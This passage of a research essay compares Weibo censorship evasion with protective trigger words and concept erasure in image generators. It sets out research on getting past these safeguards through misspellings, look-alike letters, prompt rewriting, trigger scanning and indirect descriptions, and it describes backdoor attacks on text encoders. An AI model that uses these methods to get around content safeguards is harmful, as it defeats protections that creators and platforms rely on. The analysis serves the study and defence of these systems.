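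Kappa also shows that at least one of the 100% rates is rounded. For sexual material on Latent Diffusion, kappa was 0.48, which would have been impossible if every judge had answered "no" to every image.

All of these tests used prompts that contained a word on the list, which is the easiest case to catch. Misspellings and synonyms have to be tested separately. An ordinary string match would score 100% on these prompts by definition, but China's border equipment does worse in practice, so a trained trigger is a fairly reliable way to catch a listed word.

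### A rule with two parts

Training changes nothing about the word "fire". Its vector was in the model's dictionary before the creator began, and it is the same afterwards. A user who has added the protected pseudo-word can still type "a photo of a building on fire" and get a burning building, and can still type "a painting of S*" and get Intempo. The teapot appears only when both parts are in the same prompt. Written as a rule, that is:

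```
if "S*" in prompt and any listed trigger in prompt:
    draw the target image
```

This is a keyword combination with one fixed part. As on WeChat, each part is allowed on its own, so a creator can block fire for one building without affecting fire in any other picture.

As on WeChat, the order of the parts matters little. Wu and colleagues trained with the trigger before S*, but "a depiction of a S* on fire", "on fire, a photo of a S*" and the ungrammatical "an on fire rendition of a S*" all reached 100%. "Fire, S*", which contains only half of the listed phrase, reached 99.5%.

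The file, though, contains only a vector that tends to behave like such a rule. This is why the success rates are not exactly 100% and why half a phrase can be enough.

The rule also covers only a single prompt. Someone could use S* to draw Intempo on an ordinary day and then have a separate image-editing model add flames, much as a WeChat user could spread the parts of a combination over several messages. Wu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) addresses the editing step by hiding the trigger in the picture. The company that provides the editing model trains it to recognise a faint pattern, and adds that pattern to any picture whose owner asks for protection. If someone tries to edit the picture, the model returns something meaningless, such as a black image. This works only with participating companies' models.

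### Triggers in the model itself

Other researchers have put protective triggers into the parts of an image generator that everyone shares. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) use people's names as triggers. They retrain a text encoder so that "Joe Biden", for example, produces nearly the same vectors as "a person" or "human".

A frozen copy of the original encoder serves as a teacher. On ordinary sentences, the new encoder is trained to match the teacher's output. On sentences with a listed name, it is trained to match the teacher's output for the same sentence with a neutral word in place of the name. Training takes a few minutes.

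To test the retraining, they used an attack that infers from a model's predictions whether a person's photographs were in its training data. They chose people on whom the attack had always succeeded before. After the retraining it failed on all of them, even with 64 names removed at once, and the encoder's accuracy on an ordinary image-recognition test fell by less than one percentage point. They also removed Adam Sandler from Stable Diffusion, which then drew a generic person when a prompt named him.

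Hintersdorf and colleagues considered filtering out the names, but objected that the list would have to be distributed with the model, and a list of people who want privacy is itself private information. Chinese apps exposed their blocklists in the same way by keeping them on users' phones, where researchers could copy them. A trained trigger hides its list better because nobody can read the words from the model's weights. But a nickname may get past a trained trigger, just as it may get past a plain list. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that "Terminator" would still work as a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger.

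Zhao and colleagues move further from word lists, towards something closer to a classifier. They also retrain the text encoder, but they use the meaning of a prompt as the trigger and train on many automatically generated variations of harmful prompts. They build on earlier work, including Wu and colleagues' 2023 version, and criticise the usual triggers, such as a letter or a symbol, for carrying little meaning and generalising poorly. They report removing at least 91.2% of unwanted content.

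*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop personalisation itself. A company asked to protect someone's face would plant a trigger in its image model before releasing it. If a user later trains the model on photographs of that person, it draws Superman instead. In other versions, it draws an empty background or stamps a warning pattern on the picture. Liu and two of the co-authors work at the Institute of Information Engineering in Beijing, which houses the laboratory whose files on the Great Firewall leaked in 2025, but the paper is about privacy and copyright.

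The main difficulty is that the user's own training tends to erase the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore include the user's expected training in their own, so that later training has less to change. Against DreamBooth, which personalises a model by retraining it, this lowered the similarity between the output and the protected subject from 0.83 to 0.34, where 1 is identical. Against textual inversion, which learns a new vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged, the similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.66. The new vector can partly avoid a trigger stored in the weights.

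PersGuard is also sensitive to wording. In one comparison, the similarity was 0.24 when the user trained with the placeholder and captions the company had expected, and 0.78 when the user chose others. Training the trigger on a mixture of placeholders and captions lowered the similarity in the second case to 0.53. The captions mattered more than the placeholders.

All of these schemes fail if the user has a clean copy of the model or encoder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most people use whatever the big providers release. That may hold for new models, but nobody can withdraw the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded. THEMIS avoids the problem by putting the trigger in the personalised concept file, provided that the user cannot get that file elsewhere.

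### A successor for larger files

Wu and colleagues' method requires the creator to train the pseudo-word from scratch with the triggers included. They see this as a practical obstacle, because many creators will not think of misuse until after they have uploaded their file. They would like sharing sites to be able to add the protection later, without the original pictures.

Chen and colleagues offer something similar for LoRAs, which are add-on files of about 100 megabytes. A LoRA adjusts some of the image model's weights, so it can capture more than a pseudo-word can. The creator tells the site which concepts to block, and the site edits the file before publishing it. The edit takes about 14 seconds, so a site could process many uploads on one graphics card.

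The edit changes the LoRA's weights in the layers where the encoded prompt influences the image, until a blocked word has the same effect there as a harmless one. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones. A language model supplies five synonyms and five antonyms for the blocked word, and the edit redirects the synonyms to the antonyms. At each step, the program also disturbs the weights in the most damaging direction it can find and trains against that disturbance, which is meant to cover other words with similar meanings.

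An automatic detector found nudity in 28–74% of images before the edit and 2–13% after it, across six combinations of model and LoRA. The relative reductions range from 79% to 97%, and five of the six are smaller than THEMIS's 94% for the same subject on Stable Diffusion. The figures are hard to compare because Chen and colleagues found, when they checked, that the detector had wrongly flagged many of the images from edited files.

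Here the fixed part of the combination is the loaded LoRA file rather than a word in the prompt. A user can turn down a LoRA's strength, but protection against nudity held up at 40% strength and above, and a weaker setting also loses the subject or style the user wanted. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining the LoRA on unwanted pictures or using it with a different base model, but they expect both to spoil the pictures.

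### When the user treats the trigger as an attack

Most research on triggers is about malicious ones, but the tools it produces could also help someone remove a protective trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches a model's entire vocabulary for the words that set off hidden behaviour in a LoRA file. The method needs the file, the base model and the tokenizer, all of which an ordinary user has. If the same approach works on pseudo-words, a creator cannot count on the list staying secret.

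*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt without looking for the trigger. The new wording is far from the original in meaning but should still produce a similar picture. It has to be far because a trigger's influence spreads to words with nearby vectors, so a close synonym might also set it off. This spread helps a creator who has left out a synonym, but a user trying to escape it would rewrite prompts in the same way as *PEPPER*. The paper tests its method on attacks, not on protective triggers like those in THEMIS.

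### Erasing and watermarking

Concept erasure does not need a trigger. *ACE* (2025) defines it as modifying a trained model so that it can no longer generate a given object, person or style. It has improved quickly. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) removed ten concepts together from Z-Image, a recent model, turning cats into dogs and umbrellas into swords, with little effect on other pictures. But erasure removes a concept in every context and for every user. A model that cannot draw fire cannot draw a campfire, whereas the creator of the Intempo file only wants to keep fire out of pictures of Intempo. Many erasure methods also depend on the prompts used in training, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that different words with a related meaning can bring the concept back.

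*Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models* describes how to build a watermark into a pseudo-word, so that every picture made with that word carries a hidden mark that a decoder can read. The watermark does not restrict what the user can draw. It is meant to let sharing sites trace misuse and hold people accountable, which THEMIS cannot do.

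## Homophones, altered characters and misspellings

The simplest way to get a blocklisted word past a filter is to write it in a form that the filter doesn't match but the intended reader still recognises. Chinese users mostly do this with homophones, while users of an English-language image generator are more likely to try a misspelling.

### Why Mandarin has so many homophones

Mandarin has many characters but few syllables. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) found 12,166 different characters in 11.7 million Weibo posts, but only 419 syllables, ignoring tone (the pitch pattern of a syllable). That is about 29 characters per syllable, and the true average is higher because 3,365 of the characters have more than one reading. The characters are also spread unevenly across syllables, and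 one large dictionary lists 149 for *yì* alone.

Homophones cause little trouble in conversation, because modern Chinese words average about two syllables and context resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. In writing, they give people many ways to misspell a word. If each character of a two-character word has 29 candidates, there are 29 × 29 = 841 ways to write the word, and 840 of them are wrong. Someone who reads a wrong version under their breath can still hear the right one, but a blocklist entry for the original doesn't match it.

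The best-known example is "river crab" (河蟹, *héxiè*). The Chinese government promoted a "harmonious society", and 和谐 (*héxié*, "harmonise") became slang for censoring something. Posts about river crabs then spread across Weibo as a protest against censorship. The two words differ only in the tone of the second syllable but share no characters.

People also alter characters by splitting them, since many consist of simpler ones. For example, 好 ("good") is 女 ("woman") next to 子 ("child"), so a writer can replace it with 女子. Readers can recognize this as a wide 好, but a filter that looks for 好 misses it. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users split characters this way, translated listed words or made up nicknames.

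### Posting homophones on Weibo

Censors can easily add a well-known pun to a blocklist, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues wrote a program that picks a new homophone each time. For every character in a listed word, it finds all the characters with the same syllable, whatever their tone, and scores them by how common they are on Weibo. It adds up the scores for each combination, keeps the 20 highest-scoring and picks one at random. The word 政府 (*zhèngfǔ*, "government") becomes a pair of common characters that sound like *zhengfu* and usually mean nothing together. The researchers favored common characters partly because they also appear in unrelated posts, so blocking every variant would block those posts too.

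To test the program, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored between 2009 and 2014. They created 12 new accounts and posted each text twice, once unchanged and once with homophones. A separate account then checked every minute, for up to 48 hours, whether the posts were visible.

| | Unchanged | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 (90.8%) | 576 (94.7%) |
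| Removed one at a time within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| Lost in other ways, mainly account closures | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 (53.6%) | 337 (55.4%) |

Weibo refused outright only 7 of the unchanged posts and 10 of those with homophones. It accepted the other missing posts and told the senders they had been published, but never showed them to anyone else.

Homophones seem to have helped a little at this first stage, but the paper is inconsistent about how many homophone posts never appeared. The table implies 32, which would make the difference statistically significant. According to the text, the number was 46, which would lower the share that became visible to 92.4%, and chance could easily explain the gap. After 48 hours, about 41% of the posts that had become visible were gone in each group, with no significant difference between the groups.

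The paper's main finding is that, among posts Weibo removed individually, those with homophones lasted longer, an average of 3.9 hours compared with 1.3 hours for unchanged posts. This comparison uses only 31 unchanged posts, because most of the unchanged posts that disappeared did so when Weibo closed or froze the account. The lifetimes of the homophone posts also varied a lot (standard deviation 5.5 hours), so a minority of long-lived posts probably pulled up the average.

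Still, if a platform uses both software and human reviewers, one would expect a homophone to delay a post's removal but not prevent it. The software misses the homophone, so the post stays up until a reviewer sees it and recognizes the intended word as easily as the author's followers do. Even a few extra hours may help, because other users can forward the post in the meantime.

The experiment probably faced a weaker filter than the original posters had. All 608 texts had been censored before, yet more than half of the unchanged copies survived. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues say the likely reasons are that their accounts were new and had no followers, while the original posters had thousands, and that many of the topics were stale. Weibo removed a larger share of the texts first posted more recently.

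A third problem is that the researchers did not have Weibo's list. They guessed at it by looking for strings that were unusually frequent in censored posts and adding 43 popular search terms from Freeweibo, a site that republishes censored posts. Some of these strings may never have been on the list, and disguising an unlisted word achieves nothing. All three problems would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups, so homophones may have worked better for real users in 2014 than they did in this test.

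### What readers understood

For the second experiment, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues showed the homophone versions to 22 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. They wrote the instructions in Chinese to keep out anyone who couldn't read it. Three people read each post, for a total of 1,824 readings. The researchers told readers that homophones had replaced some of the words and asked them to point out the replacements, guess the originals and say whether the post was hard to understand.

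They reported difficulty in only 52 readings. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three readers had no trouble.

The readers recovered all of the disguised words in 30% of readings and at least half in 60%, even though the researchers also accepted partial answers. In the other 40%, they recovered fewer than half but still usually said that they understood the post. Some may have overestimated their understanding, but readers can also follow a post without solving every word, because the rest of the text reveals the topic. The author's real followers would have had an easier time, since they would know who was writing and what was in the news that week.

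### Misspelling a trigger word

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on trigger words in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using protected pseudo-words for which they had listed only the correct spellings. They wrote prompts with two misspellings each of "fire", "naked", "jail" and "prison". The table gives both results for each word.

| Listed word | Cosine similarity of the misspellings to the word | Protection success rate | Similarity of the pictures to the target image |
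|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.90, 0.92 | 94%, 95% | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Naked | 0.87, 0.87 | 92%, 93% | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Jail | 0.89, 0.90 | 94%, 93% | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Prison | 0.89, 0.91 | 92%, 89% | 0.70, 0.68 |

A plain blocklist with the same four entries would have missed nearly all of these misspellings, but the trained triggers stopped at least 89% of the pictures.

Protection was slightly less successful when triggers were misspelled. On the same model, the protection success rate for correctly spelled triggers was 95–98% in the scenarios that cover these words. Misspelling them raised the number of unwanted pictures from roughly 2–5 per 100 to 5–11 per 100.

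Wu and colleagues did not test the misspellings with an ordinary pseudo-word, so it is unclear how many of these prompts would have failed without any protection. But the last column of the table, which gives similarity to the target image, shows that the misspellings did set off the triggers. Pictures from misspelled prompts with protected pseudo-words scored 0.68 to 0.78, about the same as those from correctly spelled ones, while pictures from correctly spelled triggers with ordinary pseudo-words scored only 0.51 to 0.56.

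### Why a near miss still counts

The resemblance between a misspelling and the original word must come from the text encoder, which gives "fyre" a vector close to the one for "fire". The encoder learned from an enormous number of web captions, some of which no doubt contained spelling mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest at one point that the tokenizer corrects the misspelling, but a tokenizer only splits text into pieces, and they also report that it splits the misspellings differently from the original words.

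The trigger depends on that vector, so if "fyre" has nearly the same effect on S* as "fire", the model generates nearly the same teapot.

A user cannot avoid the trigger by choosing a misspelling whose vector is further from the one for "fire", because a misspelling produces flames only if the encoder gives it a similar vector. The closer the two vectors are, the more likely the misspelling is to produce flames and to set off the trigger.

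Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding random noise to the vector of the trigger word. With a little noise, the target image still appeared. With more, the pictures' similarity to the target image fell from over 0.7 to 0.55, which suggests that the trigger was no longer working properly. The protection success rate still stayed high, because the word had by then lost its meaning for the model and could not produce the unwanted scene either.

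Random noise is a clumsy attack, and a determined user would instead search for a string that keeps the flames and avoids the trigger. Wu and colleagues tried this with SneakyPrompt, an existing program that tests made-up strings and learns from the resulting pictures. It found strings that brought back the fire, but the pictures no longer showed the protected subject, the Eiffel Tower. The researchers suggest that the model cannot combine such a string with the pseudo-word the way it combines ordinary words. They report similarity scores and sample pictures for this attack but no protection success rate, so it is hard to say how often the attack fails.

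### Sound and spelling

Homophones work on Weibo because the software compares characters, while readers can recognize the intended word by its sound. In a post about a deleted article, readers understand 河蟹 ("river crab") as a reference to 和谐 ("harmony"), a euphemism for censorship, because the two words sound alike. Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned from written captions, so a word's sound can matter only as far as the spelling reflects it. A prompt containing "river crab" would therefore be interpreted as a request for a picture of a crab.

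Two misspellings of "fire" weakly suggest that sound makes no difference. Wu and colleagues used "fyre", which sounds like "fire", and "frre", which is unpronounceable. "Frre" had the higher cosine similarity to "fire" (0.92 against 0.90), and the trigger blocked both about equally often. If the encoder captured pronunciation, "fyre" would probably be closer, but two misspellings are too few to prove anything.

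A sound-alike that is also a real word should be even less useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) describes using typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings to provoke mistakes in image models. In its sound-alike example, "a red ball" becomes "a read ball". A listener would still think of the colour, but the model's dictionary has a separate vector for "read", learned from captions about reading.

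### Look-alike letters

The Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А, for example, look the same, but each has its own number in Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text. A word with one letter replaced by a lookalike can therefore pass a blocklist without looking odd to a reader. Splitting a Chinese character works in a similar way, since readers can still recognise the word by sight.

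Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested lookalike letters from other alphabets on DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI ran on its own servers. When they replaced the B of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic letter, DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben. One foreign letter was usually enough to remove an object from the picture, but if the object's name had several words, each word needed one. The researchers report that they could hide any object this way, but they show sample pictures and give no success rate.

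The foreign letters also changed the pictures. When Struppek and colleagues replaced only the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek one, the cities looked Greek. The researchers traced this to the text encoder, which puts characters from different scripts in different regions of its vector space.

These results support the argument about misspellings. A look-alike letter in "fire" would probably move the word far enough to avoid a trigger, but the fire would probably also disappear from the image. This is an inference, because Struppek and colleagues studied ordinary prompts without protective triggers.

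Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, looked for the most damaging misspellings. Their program changes one or two characters of a caption to move its vector as far as possible from the original. They don't let it create new English words, since changing "cat" to "car" would prove little. They tried it on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with two text encoders. Two of five sample captions produced completely different pictures when the program changed two characters.

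So mild misspellings tend to keep both the meaning and the trigger, and severe ones can lose the meaning. To evade the block, a user needs a spelling that is far enough from "fire" to avoid the trigger but close enough that the model still draws flames. The results for Wu and colleagues' eight misspellings do not rule out such a spelling. The one that got through most often, at 11%, was a misspelling of "prison" with a higher cosine similarity than six of the other seven. Within this narrow range, the similarity score is evidently a poor guide to what will get through.

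### Triggers that a typo disables

Some research on malicious triggers seems to point the other way. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that makes small random changes to every prompt. It replaces some words with synonyms or translations, turns look-alike letters back into Latin ones, and adds, drops or swaps occasional letters. One of the attacks tested used textual inversion, as Wu and colleagues' method does, to make the phrase "beautiful car" produce a chow chow, a breed of dog. The attack worked every time without the defence and never with it. In the researchers' example, the altered prompt "a photo of beautful car" produced a car.

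The two results are consistent because the methods add different words to the model's dictionary. The attacker had added "beautiful car" as a single entry with its own learned vector, so that entry appears in the prompt only if the user types the phrase exactly. In Wu and colleagues' method, "fire" keeps its ordinary vector, and the only new entry is S*.

```
The attack
  "beautiful car"   → one new entry                    → a dog
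  "beautful car"    → entry not found, ordinary pieces → a car

Trigger-word blocking
  "fire" with S*    → ordinary vector beside S*        → target image
  "fyre" with S*    → similar vector beside S*         → usually the target image
```

Like a blocklist entry, the attack depends on an exact string. Chew and colleagues found that training had moved the vector for "beautiful car" away from its former neighbours and towards "chow chow". The vectors for phrases such as "beautiful automobile" had not moved, so those phrases still produced images of cars.

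Trigger-word blocking depends on an exact string only for the pseudo-word's name. A user who misspells that name will not get the teapot, but they will not get Intempo either.

The defence was less effective against attacks that change the image model itself. Another attack had trained two triggers into the diffusion model, and the defence reduced their success rates from about 100% to 28% and 30%. A year later, in *PEPPER*, Chew and colleagues tested the same defence against EvilEdit, which edits the diffusion model so that words close to the trigger also activate the attack. EvilEdit still succeeded in 63% of cases by one automatic measure and 32% by another.

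The pictures also got worse. On a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the older program scored 85 and PEPPER's own way of rewriting prompts scored 38. The researchers attribute the older program's result to its letter changes, which can turn "cat" into "car" and "pen" into "pan". When a trigger covers many similar words, random typos have to distort the prompt fairly heavily to avoid it. This is also a problem for someone who wants a recognisable picture of Intempo on fire.

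### Encoders that cope better with misspellings

Most of this evidence concerns CLIP, the encoder in older versions of Stable Diffusion. Some image generators from 2025 and 2026 instead encode the prompt with a large language model. These models are trained on far more text, often in many languages, and may handle misspelled words better.

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) provides some evidence for this from image search. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 queries against about a million video frames, altered the queries slightly and checked how much the ranking of results changed. With the older encoders, even a full stop at the end of a query could change the ranking. Two systems held up best against typos and changes of case or punctuation. One used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, as its text encoder, and the other had extra training on altered letters. Image search and image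 generation are different tasks, but both start by turning text into vectors.

Encoders that are not language models can also be improved in this way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained CLIP encoders to give an altered caption nearly the same vector as the original. With these encoders in SDXL, all five sample captions produced pictures that resembled the originals, apart from errors such as the wrong number of objects. Struppek and colleagues retrained an encoder to treat five look-alike letters as the Latin o, which took 500 training steps and hardly affected picture quality. A spell-checker can also correct some alterations before the prompt reaches the encoder. *ProTIP* (2024) compares three spell-checkers and finds that they can make image models more resistant to misspelled prompts.

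All of these changes make "fyre" behave more like "fire", which helps a user who wants flames but should strengthen the trigger just as much. If the encoder read every misspelling as the intended word, the protection success rate should return to the level for correct spelling. With a Chinese blocklist, the disguise works better as readers get better at solving homophones, but the list is no more likely to catch it.

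Newer encoders don't affect pseudo-words that people have already downloaded. A pseudo-word made for Stable Diffusion 2.1 will still use the encoder that Wu and colleagues tested.

For new models, covering more languages could matter more than handling spelling better. An encoder trained mostly on English captions may not capture the meaning of the Thai or Finnish word for "fire". A multilingual encoder may capture it well, and then the trigger's success depends on how close that word's vector is to the English one. Struppek and colleagues found that a multilingual version of CLIP did not show the standard version's strong links between scripts and cultures, which suggests that it handles foreign characters more evenly. They did not measure how close translations are to each other. A cautious creator would have to check the translations or list them too.

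A language model may even understand some Chinese puns. "River crab" is old enough that a model trained on Chinese websites has probably seen it explained. A random homophone from Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' program would be harder, although the model might work out the meaning from the surrounding text, as the human readers did.

This ability could expose a weakness in the trigger. A language model may identify a heavily disguised word only in its later layers. The trigger was trained on plain captions, in which the listed word is recognisable from the start, and it may depend on how the early layers process S*. If so, the encoder could pass on both the building and the fire without setting off the trigger. Wu and colleagues' misspelling test cannot settle this, because it used only mild misspellings and a CLIP encoder.

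## Synonyms, allusion and description

Instead of replacing a listed word with a homophone, Chinese users can convey the subject by a nickname, an allusion or a description. Perhaps the best-known example is "May 35th", which refers to the Tiananmen massacre of June 4 by counting four days past the end of May. A filter that looks for 六四 ("six-four") does not match it, but a reader who knows about the massacre can work out the date.

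Substitute names for people often depend on shared knowledge. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Be Appropriate and Funny*, give the example of Zhou Yongkang, a senior politician whom users called "Instant Noodles" because his name shares the character 康 with Master Kang, a noodle brand. Wang Yongping became "Miracle Brother" after he said it was a miracle that a girl had survived a train collision in 2011. The nickname is sarcastic, and a blocklist entry for Wang would not match it.

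Other substitutes draw on history. Ji and Knight (2018), in *Creative Language Encoding under Censorship*, explain why users called the disgraced politician Bo Xilai the "Conquer West King". The king governed the same region as Bo about four hundred years ago, and his career also ended in downfall and arrest. When a popular humour app shut down permanently in April 2018, its fans protested with a song that mentioned snow in June, an idiom for injustice.

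### Substitute terms on Weibo

Chen, Zhang and Wilson, in *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), measured how often people use such terms. They followed about 280,000 Weibo users for 44 days in spring 2013 and identified 37 trending topics. In 11 of them, users had coined new substitute terms, which the researchers defined as terms used no more than 100 times before the topic began.

Weibo censored two of these topics especially heavily, one about a county official whom people mocked for his expensive watch after an earthquake and the other about a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi. Users called the official "brother watch-print" or "brother no-watch", and the driver "Beijing taxi driver". In these two topics, 63–97% of posts and comments contained a substitute, depending on the type of user. Substitutes were uncommon even in moderately censored topics.

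People coined the substitute terms at about the time a topic began to trend, before Weibo started removing posts. In the taxi topic, the driver's name and its substitute were equally common at first. Ten hours after Weibo began to remove posts with the name, use of the substitute rose sharply. Chen and colleagues saw this jump in only one topic and warn that something else may have caused it.

Only about 9% of users wrote both the original word and a substitute within a topic, so the shift to substitutes came mostly from newcomers who picked up the term others were already using.

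Chen and colleagues showed that substitutes spread under censorship, but they did not compare how long posts lasted with and without them, so the study does not show that substitutes kept posts online. Weibo removed 82% of the posts they collected about the official, even though substitutes were the norm in that topic, so the substitutes probably did not save most of those posts. Most of the word counts also come from comments, which Weibo did not seem to censor at the time, so a commenter who wrote "brother watch-print" had little to evade and may just have enjoyed the joke.

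Zhang and colleagues also found that evasion is often not the main motive. They sorted 548 substitute names by purpose and attributed only 7% to avoiding censorship alone. Humour or vividness accounted for 26%, strong feeling for 16%, and a mixture of motives for 25%.

### How many readers follow an allusion

About half of the 548 names refer to the named person's character, reputation or likeness to a historical figure. Only about 14% rely on sound or on splitting a character. A reader can work out a homophone from its sound, but has to know the story behind "Miracle Brother" to understand it.

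Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers understand such names by showing 187 of them, referring to 55 people, to nine native speakers who regularly used Chinese social media. They said whom each name referred to and how sure they were, with "pretty sure" scored as 100%, "not sure" as 50% and "no clues" as 0%. The average was 76%. Ordinary nicknames, such as "Old Jiang" for Jiang Zemin, averaged 94% and names of historical figures averaged 66%, but the test included only ten nicknames and nine historical figures.

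The readers differed more than the average suggests, and only 64 of the 187 names (34%) were understood by all nine. By contrast, *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo* reports that most readers understood 99% of the posts in the homophone experiment, although those readers had a whole post for context.

The real figure for allusions could be lower than 76%, because the researchers left out names based on reputation and public perception, the largest group in their sample and the one they considered hardest to imitate. They attributed the failures to names that were too new or described the person poorly, and to readers who did not follow the news closely enough to know the person.

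The researchers also wrote a program that generates substitute names. Its names scored 67% overall but only 5% when it chose a historical figure. The program picked figures by comparing the contexts in which names appear, and its choices, such as the philosopher Lao Tze for the basketball player Jeremy Lin, evidently meant little to readers.

To simulate a censor decoding substitute names by computer, Zhang and colleagues used a method that Huang and others published in 2013. It picks out suspicious terms in posts and then searches for the person each one refers to. The method detected names generated by the program less often than names people had invented, but it was better at matching them to the right person. The researchers think people's allusions were harder to match because they are less direct.

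An allusion therefore has to be clear to the intended readers but not to the censor, who may read the same news. Chen and colleagues found that celebrities used fewer substitutes in comments than other users did, and suggest that the celebrities avoided terms a large audience might not understand. A small group can use more obscure terms. Ji and Knight point out that a whole passage can also have a coded meaning without any single term being coded.

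Most allusions of this kind would be useless in a prompt for Stable Diffusion. "Instant Noodles" would probably produce noodles, since the encoder learned the phrase from captions on pictures of noodles. The Chinese technique that carries over best is plain description, as in "Beijing taxi driver", because the words describe what the reader is supposed to picture.

### Synonyms of a trigger word

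Wu and colleagues tested synonyms on a pseudo-word for which they had listed one trigger word. They searched for unlisted words with vectors close to the trigger's, put each one in a prompt with the pseudo-word, and had people judge the pictures. They also ran the prompts through the text encoder to measure how similar each synonym was to the trigger in context.

As the synonyms' cosine similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.76, the protection success rate rose from about 86% to nearly 100%. The pictures also became more similar to the target image, so the closest synonyms set off the trigger most reliably.

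These similarity scores cannot be compared with the scores of about 0.9 for misspellings, which came from comparing the vectors of single words. The synonym scores came from comparing vectors that the encoder had already adjusted to the rest of the prompt.

Some synonyms did not seem to set off the trigger, but they did not produce the unwanted scene either. Wu and colleagues suggest that training also makes the pseudo-word combine less well with words related to the trigger. If "on fire" is a trigger, a related word may fail to produce an image of Intempo burning, even when no teapot appears. This helps the creator, but it could also spoil harmless prompts.

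The researchers still advise creators to list as many synonyms as possible. Protection reached 94–100% in their test with three groups of synonyms, but that test used only words on the list. In another test, on Latent Diffusion, they listed up to eight groups of 8–15 words each, or roughly 64 to 120 words, and protection stayed at about 94% or higher. A list that long should cover most of the obvious single-word synonyms for a few subjects. Longer lists made the harmless pictures worse, which limits how many words a creator can add.

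### Is roundabout wording too weak?

Wu and colleagues rely on the argument that wording far enough from "on fire" to avoid the trigger will also be too far from it to produce a fire.

The researchers cite the synonym test as evidence, but its results do not fit their argument very well. Wording too weak to produce a fire counts as a success for the creator, so if the argument held within the tested range, protection should have risen again for the least similar words. Instead, those words got through most often. They were different enough from the trigger to weaken its effect, but the model could still draw the scene from them. Protection might rise again at similarities below 0.66, but the researchers did not test words that different.

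The choice of words also favoured the trigger, because searching near its vector finds the words most likely to set it off. Someone trying to evade the block would have no reason to use only those words.

Another problem is that the test had no baseline. Wu and colleagues did not report how often each synonym produced the unwanted scene with an ordinary pseudo-word. Suppose a synonym produces it in 12% of pictures with the ordinary pseudo-word and 10% with the protected one. The protection success rate is 90%, but the trigger has prevented only one-sixth of the unwanted pictures:

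```
cut = 1 − (protected share / ordinary share)
    = 1 − (10 / 12)
    = 17%
```

If ordinary pseudo-words produced the unwanted scene in 90% of pictures, the same 90% success rate would mean an 89% cut in that share. Even for listed words, ordinary pseudo-words failed to produce the unwanted scene in 2–47% of pictures, so the missing baselines could matter a lot.

The most important gap is that all the synonyms were single words. A prompt can describe a scene by its visible parts without naming it. For example, a request for a cake with candles, balloons and children in paper hats could produce a picture of a birthday party. None of these words means "party", and some of their vectors may be far from that word's vector, but together they specify the picture. The argument holds only if no such description is both far from the trigger and good enough to produce the scene.

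Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this with two automated attacks that looked for a replacement for the trigger. In one, they trained a second pseudo-word to stand for fire. It avoided the trigger and produced flames, but the protected subject disappeared from the pictures. In the other, a program called PeZ searched for strings of text with an effect similar to the trigger's. The researchers say these strings still set off the trigger because their vectors were close to those of listed words.

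Neither result provides much evidence about descriptions in plain English. The researchers think the second pseudo-word failed because the model could not combine it with the subject the way it combines ordinary words. A description uses ordinary words, which appear together in many of the captions the model was trained on.

### Erased concepts that come back

Research on erasing concepts from image models provides better evidence about descriptions. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on more than 200 concepts, from household objects to company logos. They asked ChatGPT for five short and five long descriptions of each concept that avoided its name. Except for celebrities and art styles, they also asked for ten synonyms or other names for each concept. People checked that the indirect prompts made sense.

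The researchers generated 30 pictures for each prompt and used automatic classifiers to check for the concept. They also ran the same prompts on the unmodified models as a baseline, which the trigger-word test lacks. The table below shows the share of pictures that contained the concept before and after erasure with MACE, a method that redirects a concept to something unrelated. The reductions are calculated from the averages Wei and colleagues report.

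| Prompt | Objects, before → after | Cut | Harmful content, before → after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% → 1.4% | 99% | 52.9% → 18.6% | 65% |
| Synonym | 59.1% → 9.5% | 84% | 43.3% → 31.7% | 27% |
| Short description | 70.7% → 23.6% | 67% | 24.7% → 20.9% | 15% |
| Long description | 76.8% → 29.5% | 62% | 39.4% → 34.5% | 12% |

Before erasure, long descriptions produced the object in 77% of pictures, compared with 59% for synonyms, which counts against the argument about roundabout wording. A description can be further from the object's name than a synonym is and still produce the object more often.

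Erasure also worked less well against descriptions. MACE removed nearly all the objects when the prompt named them but left them in about 30% of pictures when the prompt described them at length. Two similar methods, ESD and UCE, left them in 38% and 26%.

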